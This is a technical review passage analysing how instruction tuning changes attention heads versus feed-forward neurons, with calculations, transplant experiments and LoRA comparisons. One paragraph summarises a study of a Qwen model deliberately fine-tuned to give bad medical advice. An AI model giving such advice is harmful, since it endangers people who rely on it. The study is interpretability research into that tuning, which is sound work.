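| Translation | 26.27% | 25.30% | 0.041 | 24.07% | 23.33% | 0.235 |

The linguistic levels did not change significantly in either family. Concepts based on meaning made up about 75% in all four models.

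These shifts are small. Coding rose by about one concept in 120 from LLaMA to Vicuna, and it was the only category to rise significantly in both families. Writing rose in one family and fell slightly in the other, while translation, also a user task, fell in both. Wu and colleagues suggest that Vicuna forgot some of its knowledge of other languages and that Mistral was already strong at language modelling before tuning. Either may be true, but a claim is hard to test if both rises and falls are consistent with it. With a threshold corrected for eight comparisons per family, none of the LLaMA results would be significant, but Mistral's coding and mathematics results would.

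The p-values are also limited in scope. The researchers repeated the labelling five times to even out ChatGPT's variability, so the tests mostly show whether ChatGPT would find the same difference again in the same models. They provide little evidence about whether tuning another base model would produce that difference.

The labels are also not very reliable. One list labelled "Indonesian words" includes the Japanese "desu", the Portuguese "meu" and the English "vacuum". Another, labelled "software development tools and concepts", includes "reCAPTCHA" but also "ARISTOCRAT" and "sophistication". Both lists come from a selection of well-interpreted cases. ChatGPT also classed nearly every concept as suitable for writing, so the researchers split writing into three kinds and counted a concept if it fitted any of them. In Vicuna's middle layers, about 60% of the 300 directions received any description,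 and the 300 together account for only 22.49% of the variance in the output weights.

### Whether the knowledge rotated

Wu and colleagues interpret the shift in labels as a slight rotation of the feed-forward layers' knowledge. A literal rotation would turn the directions $v_r$ but leave the values $\lambda_r$ unchanged. LLaMA and Vicuna have almost identical curves for how much variance the top directions explain, which is consistent with unchanged values. But the curves would also match if the weights had hardly changed.

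Measuring the rotation requires comparing the directions themselves. If $V_{\text{base}}$ and $V_{\text{tuned}}$ hold the top 300 directions of each model as columns, the singular values of $V_{\text{base}}^\top V_{\text{tuned}}$ are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. The paper doesn't report these angles. Its evidence for rotation is the change in the proportions of ChatGPT's labels, so "rotate" is an interpretation.

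Even large angles between individual directions could mean little. Take two directions with $\lambda$ values of 1.00 and 0.99, and a small change that mixes them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.00&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1.00&0.01\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has changed by about 1%, but its main directions have turned by 32 degrees. If the second value had been 0.50, the same change would have turned them by about 1 degree. Directions with similar $\lambda$ values are therefore unstable. There are probably many of them here, because the top 300 directions explain, on average, only about three times as much variance as they would if all 4,096 explained the same amount. Small changes to the weights could reshuffle the word lists, and so change the labels, without much effect on what the module does.

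The researchers did not transplant, remove or edit any weights, so they did not test whether the attention or feed-forward changes they describe make Vicuna follow instructions. They left preference tuning to future work.

### The influence of instruction words on the response

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Wu and colleagues measured something closer to behaviour, which was how much each prompt word influences the response. They defined the importance of prompt word $x_n$ to response word $y_m$ as the drop in the probability of $y_m$ when $x_n$ is missing, and approximated it with gradients. They then gave each prompt word a density score, designed to be high for words that influence the response throughout.

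On three sets of prompts, instruction words scored higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA: 1.13 against 0.94, 1.56 against 1.27, and 1.34 against 1.18. Within Vicuna, they also scored higher when the response followed the request. But the score can mislead, because instruction words still appeared influential throughout one response in which Vicuna mostly repeated the prompt. Each model's score also comes from its own responses, so differences between those responses may explain part of the gap.

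*LsrIF* (2026) gives similar examples from two newer Qwen-based models. After training on instructions with a logical structure, importance became more concentrated on words such as "First", "then" and "if". Neither result shows whether the change is in the attention or the feed-forward layers, because a prompt word's influence passes through both.

### Sensitivity to instructions in deeper layers

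Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, seem at first to contradict the finding about lower layers. They measured attention patterns in running models, using LLaMA, Vicuna and Alpaca, another model tuned from LLaMA. The text was sentences from five science articles, with and without a prefix such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:". They then compared the attention between the words of the sentence itself in the two cases, averaged over the heads of a layer:

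$$D(A,B)=\tfrac12\sum_i\big[\mathrm{KL}(A_i\Vert B_i)+\mathrm{KL}(B_i\Vert A_i)\big]$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are the shares of attention that word $i$ gives to the other words without and with the prefix, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For comparison, they used the difference between two versions of Vicuna-13B trained on the same data.

The prefix changed attention in all the models by more than the yardstick, especially in the shallower layers. The effect faded with depth in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of five random words did not produce this gap between tuned and untuned models in most layers, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gap. When the prefix stayed the same, tuning changed attention very little. Only Vicuna-13B among the tuned models differed from LLaMA by more than the yardstick.

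The two findings are compatible because one concerns weights and the other attention patterns. As in the earlier two-layer example, a change in an early layer can alter the attention of later heads whose weights stay the same. If tuning made a head in layer 3 attend more to the word "paraphrase", Gao and colleagues could detect the effect in layer 28, while the word-pair method would detect the change in layer 3.

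A changed feed-forward module in layer 3 could have the same effect on layer 28, so the deeper sensitivity is not evidence that attention weights carry the change. Tuning may also have changed the late heads' weights in ways that raw word embeddings cannot reveal. Gao and colleagues compared attention only within the sentence, so they did not test whether tuned models attend more to the instruction itself. Sun and colleagues later measured this in Llama heads.

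Work on newer models suggests that tuning builds on attention heads that already respond to tasks in the base model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identified heads whose outputs, when converted into words, name the task. Given a request for an antonym, such a head produces words like "opposite" and "reverse". The base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B share most of these heads, and activating them has a comparable effect on the answers in both.

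For most tasks, the tuned models have more attention heads whose top ten words include a task word in at least 10% of prompts. Some of the extra heads may have done this before tuning, but too rarely to meet the 10% threshold. Pandere and Ranka (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, likewise found that tuning reweights the late heads that settle conflicts between the prompt and stored facts rather than replacing them.

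### Forcing attention onto the instruction

If tuning worked by making heads attend more to instructions, forcing them to do so should also improve compliance. Several groups have tried this without changing any weights. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant case, because it included untuned LLaMA-7B. In selected heads, they multiplied the attention to everything outside the instruction by 0.01 and rescaled the total to 1. This would raise a head's attention to the instruction from 5% to 84%, for example.

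Asked to state a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, LLaMA produced valid JSON 60.0% of the time without this intervention and 96.6% with it, and the share of answers that were also correct rose from 54.9% to 85.1%. Some of that gain came from using examples of the same task to choose the heads. With heads chosen only on other tasks, valid JSON still rose to 88.2%, but correct answers fell to 49.1%. In GPT-J, another untuned model, using same-task examples raised valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered correct answers from 25.1% to 18.6%. With heads chosen only on other tasks, valid JSON reached just 46.7%, but correct answers rose to 34.7%. Attention to the instruction therefore improved the format in all four cases but correctness in only two.

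The method also works for facts. When Zhang and colleagues highlighted a new fact that contradicted an old one, LLaMA favored the new fact in 99.6% of cases, up from 58.5%.

Tuned models also benefit from extra attention to the instruction. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) raises the instruction's attention scores in every head where its share of attention falls below a target, usually 10%. If the share is 5%, the method adds $\log(0.10/0.05)$ to those scores, which doubles their weight before rescaling and brings the share to about 9.5%. On IFEval, which tests checkable requirements such as a minimum word count, the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in seven tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The method did not help with requirements such as being helpful or supportive. Boosting a single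 head or layer of Llama-3.1-8B often made compliance worse than no boost, so the attention shortfall does not appear to be confined to one head or layer.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, analysed why boosting helps and when it fails. In their simplified model, $m$ rules from the instruction compete with $k$ rules from the rest of the prompt. Adding a constant $B$ to the instruction's scores multiplies the strength that competing text needs to override it by roughly

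$$\frac{m\,e^B+k}{m+k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and a tenfold boost ($e^B=10$), the factor is 1.9. The same boost weakens the influence of everything else, including text the model needs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method raised success at expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88%, but left question answering unchanged at 62.5%. When they set the target share in Venkateswaran and Contractor's method to 40%, a model told to sound sad while defining art talked about its sadness without discussing art.

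These experiments show that too little attention to the instruction limits compliance, even after tuning. The LLaMA result shows that an untuned model can already do much of what a formatting instruction requires once its heads attend to it. The experiments don't show that Vicuna's compliance improved because tuning increased this attention. A closer test would raise LLaMA's attention to the instruction only to Vicuna's level and measure how much of the compliance gap between the two models closes.

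Even that test would leave the carrier open, as a variant of the method makes clear. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, boost attention by editing the key vectors of the highlighted text:

$$k'=k+g\,kP$$

where $P$ picks out directions that distinguish relevant from irrelevant text and $g$ sets the strength. On a task that required replacing "he" and "she" with "they", this raised Gemma3-4B's score from 35 to 81, compared with 49 for random directions. Since $k=xW_K$, tuning could produce similar keys by changing the key weights to $W_K(I+gP)$. It could also leave $W_K$ alone and change an earlier feed-forward module so that $x$ itself contains more of those directions.

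## Copying tuned heads and neurons into Llama base models

Copying weights from a tuned model into its base model comes closer to identifying which weights carry the tuning, because any change in the base model's behavior must come from the copied weights. Sun and colleagues did this for individual attention heads and neurons in the three Llama pairs whose weight changes they also compared. They used six formatting instructions from IFEval: write everything in capital letters, use no commas, put a title in double angle brackets, wrap the answer in quotation marks, divide it into sections, and highlight a set number of sections.

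Sun and colleagues scored each copied head or neuron using a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction. Checking whether the answer obeys the instruction would be a poor score, because Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 229,376 feed-forward neurons, and copying just one will rarely turn an ordinary answer into one in capitals. Nearly all would score zero. They also considered text-level scores too unstable, and the next token's probability too narrow because the model has to keep obeying for the whole answer.

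### The instruction direction

To find this direction, they ran the tuned model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained the instruction. At one fixed token and layer $l$, they subtracted one residual vector from the other and averaged over the $N$ pairs:

$$v^{(l)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[z_l(x_i^{\text{with}})-z_l(x_i^{\text{without}})\Big]$$

What the two prompts share, such as their topic, mostly cancels out. What remains is the average effect of the instruction.

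The researchers then added this vector to the base model's residual stream at different layers and kept the layer where it improved compliance most. This anchor layer was 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model. For each prompt, they added only enough of the vector to make up the shortfall from the tuned model's average.

With this vector, the base models followed the instructions about as well as the tuned ones, and slightly better on titles in the 3B and 13B models and on avoiding commas in the 3B model. The base model's later layers can therefore turn the direction into formatted text without any tuning. The base model mostly lacks the ability to produce enough of the direction from the instruction.

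### Scoring one transplant

The score $F$ is the similarity (presumably the cosine) between $v$ and the residual vector at the anchor layer. Restoration is again the share of the gap between the base and tuned models that a transplant closes, now averaged over prompts. Here is an invented example with residual vectors of only two numbers, in which $v$ points along the first:

| Weights copied into the base model | Residual vector | Cosine with $v$ | Restoration |
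|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0 |
| One head | (1.2, 3) | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Neuron A | (2, 3) | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Neurons A and B | (3, 3) | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| All | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 1 |

Neuron B adds the same vector as neuron A but raises restoration by only 0.24 when A is already present. Adding their individual scores would give 0.75 for the pair, so the effect of a group has to be tested separately.

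Testing every neuron this way is slow, so Sun and colleagues estimated most neuron scores with the first-order approximation described earlier. They applied it to the weights that a transplant would copy and divided the result by the gap between the two models. In the example, the slope along the first number is 0.28, which gives neuron A an estimated restoration of 0.45 instead of the true 0.38. One computation gives the gradients for all components, so ranking them takes seconds.

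| Model | Agreement on top 20 heads | Agreement on top 1,000 neurons | Exact neuron ranking | Approximate neuron ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Two random selections would share about 3% of heads and 0.4% of neurons in the 3B model, so the approximation is informative. But in the 13B model it misses half of the most important neurons. It is also somewhat unclear what the neuron figures measure, because Sun and colleagues call them the overlap of the top 1,000 neurons in the main text and the overlap of the top 10 feed-forward layers in the supplement.

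Neurons that barely activate in the base model are one likely source of error. Suppose a neuron's effect is its activation times how far its output vector points along $v$, and tuning raises both from 0.1 to 1. The true effect grows by 0.99. The approximation changes one factor at a time and adds the results, so it gives only $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$.

These errors matter more for the findings about which layers contain the top neurons than for the findings about what those neurons do. The layer findings depend on the estimated ranking, but the later group tests copy the actual weights. A poor ranking would probably make the neurons in those tests look less important than they are.

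### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

For the instruction to write in capitals, Sun and colleagues found mainly neurons in the shallow layers with the transplants, and mainly heads in the middle layers and neurons near them with activation patching. They patched from the tuned model into the base model and used the same score for both methods, but the top-ranked components overlapped little. The pattern was similar in all three Llama models. In the 8B model, they also scored components by how closely the next-token probabilities matched those of the tuned model, and found nearly the same heads and neurons.

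One would expect this difference if early neurons carry the change and heads pass it on. However, the set-up also favours heads in activation patching. The researchers read the direction at one token, and information from the instruction's own tokens can reach that token only through attention. Some heads would therefore look important even if tuning had changed only feed-forward weights.

*Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, gives a possible example. The post examines a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further tuned to give bad medical advice, reportedly by changing only feed-forward output weights. It describes a search through 784 heads and 224 blocks of neurons for outputs that made the advice safer when pasted in from the original Qwen model. The search selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feed-forward blocks. Pasting in those heads'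 outputs raised safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36.

If tuning left the attention weights unchanged, activation patching selected only components whose weights had not changed. But the search first kept the 200 units that tuning had changed most, and heads with unchanged weights should have ranked behind all 224 feed-forward blocks, so none should have been kept. Tuning may have changed attention weights too, so this example is suggestive at best.

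### Removing and restoring groups

Sun and colleagues next removed groups of top-ranked components from the tuned model, or copied them into the base model, and measured compliance on IFEval. They separated components before the anchor layer, which can help produce the direction, from those after it, which can only act on it. For capitals in the 3B model, they describe these results:

| Components | Removed from the tuned model | Copied into the base model |
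|---|---|---|
| Heads before the anchor, ranked by activation patching | Compliance falls sharply | Limited recovery |
| Neurons before the anchor, ranked by transplants | Compliance falls further | Much stronger recovery |
| Heads after the anchor | Some heads matter | Weak recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor | Compliance falls rapidly | Large recovery |

The paper reports the amounts of recovery in plots and words, so their order is clearer than their exact sizes. Sample answers show the same contrast. The base model still ignored the instructions to write in capitals and to format a title when given the heads selected by activation patching, but it followed both when given the neurons selected by the transplants. The overall pattern for the title instruction was the same in all three Llama models.

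Sun and colleagues infer from this that early neurons produce the instruction signal, middle-layer heads then gather and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. The first step has the best support because copying early neurons changes only weights and leaves the rest of the computation to the base model.

The role of late neurons is harder to interpret. Adding the instruction direction made the base model comply even though its late neurons kept their original weights, so their tuned weights are not needed when the direction is strong enough. Yet copying those tuned weights also restores much of the behaviour. Tuning may have created two partly redundant routes, one that strengthens the instruction signal early and another that makes late neurons respond more strongly to a weak signal.

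Alternatively, the copied late neurons may simply make capitals more likely whatever the prompt. IFEval would not detect this, because every prompt in the test asks for capitals, so a model that always wrote in capitals would pass. Running the same transplants on prompts without the instruction would show which explanation is right, but Sun and colleagues do not report doing so.

The early neurons also work together. No single neuron accounted for compliance, but removing a fairly small set made it collapse abruptly. Removing late neurons had a more gradual effect.

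To test which weights within a neuron matter most, Sun and colleagues ranked neurons using only their gate, up or down weights and compared each list with the full ranking. The gate and up lists each shared many neurons with the full ranking, but the down list shared far fewer. Restoring the neurons selected by gate and up weights together worked best. Up weights alone worked better than gate weights alone, even though the gate weights had changed most in this model. This supports the view that tuning mainly changed when these neurons respond, and much less what they output when active.

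### Tracing the signal back from the heads

If the early neurons provide input to the middle-layer heads, tracing back from those heads should lead to the same neurons. Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching. For each head, they calculated which change to its input would most increase the anchor score. They then identified the 200 neurons whose tuned weights contributed most to such a change and compared them with the neurons they had found directly.

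| Model | Best of the 20 heads | Average of the best five | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54% | 51% | 37% |

These overlaps are averages over the six instructions. In the 3B model, the best head reached 78% for capitals but 41% for dividing the answer into sections. The averages barely changed with lists of 5,000 neurons.

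Some overlap between the two lists of 200 neurons is built in, so the chance level of well under 1% is too low a baseline. Both rankings multiply the same weight changes by slopes of the same anchor score, and a neuron's overall score counts its influence along every route to the anchor, including the routes that the tracing follows. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads would show how much overlap is built in, but Sun and colleagues report no such comparison. The overlap is consistent with their sequence but supports it less than its size suggests.

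### Attention to the instruction

Sun and colleagues also tested whether important heads attend more to the instruction after tuning, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. For the top 10 heads, they divided the average attention per instruction token by the average attention per token elsewhere in the prompt. A ratio of 1 means that instruction tokens and other prompt tokens receive equal attention on average.

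In the tuned models, the heads' attention ratios strongly favored the instruction. The ratios were much lower, close to 1, for the same heads in the base models and for randomly chosen heads in the tuned models. This held in all three Llama models, so tuning probably does increase attention to instructions, at least for these heads and formatting tasks.

Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that heads route the instruction signal and do not store the ability to follow it. But attention could be higher either because early neurons changed the vectors that the head reads, as in the "Summarise" example, or because tuning changed the head's own query weights.

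The method for choosing the heads suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. According to the supplement, these heads ranked highest in weight transplants, so copying their own query and output weights moved the base model further towards the instruction direction than copying those of other heads. Copying only the query weights and measuring attention again would show how much of the increase comes from the head itself.

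### How fair the comparison is to heads

A transplanted neuron arrives complete, but a transplanted head comes without its key and value weights. Ignoring position encoding, a head's attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices. If tuning changes these by $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$, the product becomes

$$(W_Q+\Delta_Q)(W_K+\Delta_K)^\top=W_QW_K^\top+\Delta_QW_K^\top+W_Q\Delta_K^\top+\Delta_Q\Delta_K^\top$$

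Copying the query weights transfers only the term $\Delta_QW_K^\top$ and omits the last two terms. The copied output weights are likewise combined with the base model's value weights. If tuning adjusted these matrices to work together, the transplant may restore very little even when the attention module as a whole carries part of the change. A full transplant would be possible in Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own key and value weights, but Sun and colleagues define the transplant the same way for all models.

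They also copied many more neurons than heads. In one set of tests they restored between 1% and 5% of each. The models' dimensions imply these totals at 5%:

| Model | Heads | Weights in those heads | Neurons | Weights in those neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34 | 27 million | 11,469 | 106 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 53 million | 22,938 | 282 million |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 | 105 million | 27,648 | 425 million |

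The neuron transplants therefore contain four to five times as many weights. Sun and colleagues include random components as a control, which helps rule out the possibility that copying any large set of neurons would be enough. But this control doesn't show how heads would compare with neurons if both transplants had the same number of weights.

The sharpest contrast in the results is between heads that restored little and neurons that restored a lot, but the heads came from the activation-patching ranking and the neurons from the transplant ranking. The activation-patching ranking is likely to do worse at restoration because it doesn't select components for what their own weights contribute. A fairer comparison would use the transplant ranking for both. Sun and colleagues include heads chosen this way in their plots across the six instructions, and conclude that neurons still have the stronger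 role as sources.

Even a fair ranking could underestimate heads if they depend on the neurons. Here are invented compliance rates for four versions of a model:

| | Base neurons | Tuned neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Base heads** | 0% | 60% |
| **Tuned heads** | 10% | 100% |

Copying the tuned heads into the base model raises its score by 10 points, but restoring the base heads in the tuned model lowers its score by 40. The heads look necessary but insufficient, like the heads in the experiment, even though tuning stored an important part of the change in them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, 2026) examines the related problem in activation patching, where ranking components by their individual effects can miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find.

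The most informative test would therefore put the base weights of the heads back into the tuned model. If the model stopped following instructions, the changes to the heads would matter; otherwise, the heads would be working with the weights they had before tuning. Sun and colleagues may have run this test, but their description is ambiguous. They define ablation with the same replacement operation as restoration, yet elsewhere call it knocking components out, which usually means zeroing their output. If they zeroed the output, a drop in compliance would be weak evidence about tuning, as in Shao and Wu's ablation.

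### Other instructions and model families

The division between heads and neurons recurred across the six instructions, but the components mostly differed. Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 neurons before the anchor for one instruction and tested the model on all six. Recovery was usually strongest for the instruction used to select the neurons, with some carry-over to the others. Tuning seems to have changed partly separate sets of neurons for capitals, titles and commas, with little sign of a general set for following instructions.

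Sun and colleagues chose these six IFEval instructions because the others gave directions too weak for reliable analysis. An instruction the model can represent as one steady direction may well be easier to carry in a few early neurons than one that requires tracking the answer so far, such as a word limit. The results may not extend to instructions that require such tracking, and it is even less clear that they extend to politeness or refusal.

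The results also depend on taking the direction from the tuned model. A transplant that made the base model obey through a different internal mechanism could score poorly. This concern is limited because adding the direction does make the base model comply, and the tests on groups measure actual answers.

In the supplement, Sun and colleagues repeat the removals and transplants with Gemma 2 2B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-3B. They report that in all three, as in Llama, neurons carried and executed the instruction while heads acted as bottlenecks. This makes it unlikely that the contrast is peculiar to Llama. But they tested only the instruction to write in capitals, and they didn't separate components before and after the anchor, so the order of early neurons, middle heads and late neurons remains untested in these models.

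Sun and colleagues used their scores to merge specialised versions of Llama-2-13B, choosing how much weight to give each version for each head and neuron. A coding model merged with an instruction-tuned one this way scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for a plain average. But the instruction-tuned model scored only 35.5% by itself, so preserving the heads and neurons that carry its instruction tuning cannot fully explain the merged model's higher score. The method also used heads and neurons together, so the gain does not show which kind mattered more.

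Attention plays a larger part in transplants of facts learned in fine-tuning, such as details of new films. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) replaced a pretrained model's weights with fine-tuned ones at selected tokens and found several pathways for retrieving such facts. One used tuned attention at the first name in the sentence and at the final token, together with tuned feed-forward weights in the last layers.

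## Training only attention or only feed-forward modules

Module-restricted tuning limits which matrices can change, usually by adding LoRA adapters to only some of them. Weight transplants, by contrast, start from a model in which tuning could change every weight.

### From attention-only adapters to all layers

LoRA began as an attention-only method. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues adapted the attention matrices and froze the feed-forward modules for simplicity and to save parameters. They left feed-forward adapters to future work, so their choice was not based on evidence that attention was the better place to adapt.

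Training only attention weights worked well on the narrow tasks Hu and colleagues tried. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with a 4.7-million-parameter adapter and 73.8% with all 175 billion weights tuned. They also compared attention matrices at a fixed budget of about 18 million trainable parameters. Putting all of these in the query matrices gave 70.4%, while splitting them between the query and value matrices gave 73.7%. Changing what the heads copy, as well as which tokens they attend to, apparently helped.

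Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses. Adapters on only the query and value matrices did worse than full tuning, whatever their rank. Matching full tuning required adapters on every matrix in each layer. This added feed-forward adapters and more attention adapters together, so the result doesn't show which ones helped. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the QLoRA experiments also found that feed-forward adapters did better than attention adapters but worse than both together.

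In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Magicoder, a programming dataset, with adapters on the attention modules, the feed-forward modules or both, at ranks of 16, 64 and 256. Attention-only adapters did worse than feed-forward-only ones, and most of the gain from adapting both came from the feed-forward modules.

At equal rank, however, the feed-forward adapter is larger. An adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs consists of two thin matrices, so the total is

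$$\text{parameters}=\sum_{\text{matrices}} r\,(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$$

When LoRA adapters of the same rank are applied to every attention and feed-forward matrix, the feed-forward adapter is about 1.4 times the size of the attention adapter in Llama-2-7B. The ratio is 2.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose attention heads share keys and values. A fair comparison has to ensure that the feed-forward adapter doesn't perform better just because it has more parameters.

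### Equal sizes and tuned learning rates

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters on only the attention modules or only the feed-forward modules of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model in which 8 experts process each token, and every expert got its own adapter with an eighth of the total rank. The instruction data came from Tulu 3. For each set-up, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the best results. This matters because a learning rate that suits one adapter may handicap another.

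In both models, feed-forward-only training did about as well as adapting everything, and attention-only training did clearly worse. Thinking Machines Lab found the same order in two other tests, one using a small set of worked reasoning examples and the other using reinforcement learning on MATH, a dataset of math problems. In the Llama model, attention-only training at rank 256 also did worse than feed-forward-only training at rank 128, although the two adapters were about the same size (0.25 and 0.24 billion parameters).

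For the instruction data, "worse" means a higher loss. The lab chose loss because it gives cleaner comparisons than scoring sampled answers. A model with a slightly higher loss may still follow most instructions, so the result doesn't show that attention-only training fails to produce an assistant.

### What the parameter counts include

The published sizes suggest that the adapters covered more than the modules they are named for. At rank 256, the feed-forward and attention adapters add up to 0.74 billion parameters, but the lab reports 0.70 billion for the combination, so the two adapters must have some parameters in common.

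The published parameter counts for Llama-3.1-8B probably include an adapter on the output layer, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each of 128,256 tokens. In each of the model's 32 layers, adapters on the query and output matrices add $4{,}096+4{,}096$ parameters each per unit of rank, and those on the key and value matrices add $4{,}096+1{,}024$ each, for an attention total of 26,624. Adapters on the three feed-forward matrices add $3\times(4{,}096+14{,}336)=55{,}296$ per unit of rank. Multiplying these totals by 32 layers and by the rank gives counts below the published ones. An adapter on the output layer would add another $4{,}096+128{,}256=132{,}352$ parameters per unit of rank.

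| Adapter | Labelled modules only | With output layer | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, rank 256 | 218 million | 252 million | 0.25 billion |
| Feed-forward, rank 256 | 453 million | 487 million | 0.49 billion |
| Both, rank 256 | 671 million | 705 million | 0.70 billion |
| Feed-forward, rank 128 | 226 million | 243 million | 0.24 billion |

All four counts match after rounding if the output layer is included, and none match without it. The input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, has the same dimensions, so the counts alone can't show which of the two was included.

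If the parameter counts describe the adapters as trained, about 13% of the "attention-only" adapter was outside attention, in the output layer. Its output-layer adapter had rank 256, twice that of the equally large feed-forward set-up, and it still did worse. Training attention alone would therefore presumably have done no better. The claim for feed-forward modules needs a qualification, because the set-up that matched full adaptation also trained the output layer. That layer can directly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, which might be useful for learning an assistant's style.

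### Why feed-forward training might learn faster

Too little capacity is unlikely to explain why training only attention performs poorly, at least in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt supplies one bit of information, whether the answer was right, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. The lab uses this estimate to explain why rank-1 adapters on every matrix can match full tuning. Rank-1 adapters on attention alone have about 852,000 parameters, which should also be plenty.

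The lab's tentative explanation concerns how fast different modules learn. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of token $i$'s log-probability, the list of its slopes with respect to all the weights. Early in training, a small step on token $j$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of token $i$ by about

$$\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j=\eta\,\big(g_i^{\text{att}}\cdot g_j^{\text{att}}+g_i^{\text{ff}}\cdot g_j^{\text{ff}}\big)$$

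where other weights are left out. Feed-forward modules hold most of the weights, so they typically contribute most of this sum. Training them alone keeps most of the effect of full tuning, whereas training attention alone discards it.

The consequences can be seen in a model with output $y=a+3f$, where $a$ is an attention weight and $f$ is a feed-forward weight. Both start at 0, and training reduces the squared distance between $y$ and 1. Either weight can solve the task alone, with $a=1$ or $f=1/3$. But at the same small learning rate, the error shrinks nine times as fast when only $f$ is trained as when only $a$ is, because the speed is proportional to the square of the weight's coefficient. When both are trained, $f$ moves three times as far as $a$, and they end at $a=0.1$ and $f=0.3$. The feed-forward weight then supplies 90% of the output, even though the attention weight could have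 supplied all of it.

Raising the learning rate ninefold would fix attention-only training in this example. In a real model, tokens depend on the two kinds of module in different proportions, so no single learning rate can make up for the missing part for every token. That may be why the lab's sweep didn't close the gap.

If this explanation is right, feed-forward modules do better because they have so many weights, whether or not they store instructions. Results on memorising documents are consistent with this. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026), feed-forward-only adapters came close to adapters on all matrices at answering questions about documents whose text was not in the prompt. On NarrativeQA they scored 0.207 against 0.208 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than feed-forward-only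 ones across the comparisons. The paper interprets this as support for the view that feed-forward modules store facts, but it is weak evidence about facts in particular, because feed-forward-only training also does better than attention-only training when the training signal is an instruction dataset or a reward for correct mathematics.

Practical advice has changed accordingly. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, recommends adapters on all weight matrices. The guide's reproduction compares LoRA with full tuning on SmolLM3, so it does not retest attention against feed-forward modules.

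### Safety tuning with rank-1 adapters

A much smaller feed-forward change can be enough for a narrower behaviour. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward modules achieved similar safety and kept most of the reasoning ability in three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

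They compared modules in the 14B model, a version of Qwen trained to reason. For each set-up, they saved a checkpoint after each of ten passes through the data and plotted safety against reasoning scores. Adding attention adapters barely changed the best trade-offs. Within the feed-forward modules, adapting only the up matrices often worked as well as adapting all three, and worked better on two coding benchmarks. Adapting only the gate or only the down matrices gave worse trade-offs. A rank-1 adapter on all 48 up matrices has only about 0.9 million parameters.

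A rank-1 change to an up matrix has a simple form:

$$x(W_{\text{up}}+uv^\top)=xW_{\text{up}}+(x\cdot u)\,v^\top$$

A rank-one update to the up matrix responds to a single direction $u$ in the residual stream and adjusts the inputs of many neurons in the proportions given by $v$. If $u$ picked out harmful requests, the update could change which neurons contribute to the answer without changing the direction each neuron writes to the residual stream. That fits the Llama transplants, where the important neurons were easier to identify from gate and up weights than from down weights. This account doesn't explain why up matrices work better than gate matrices, which also help control neurons' activity, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave that question open.

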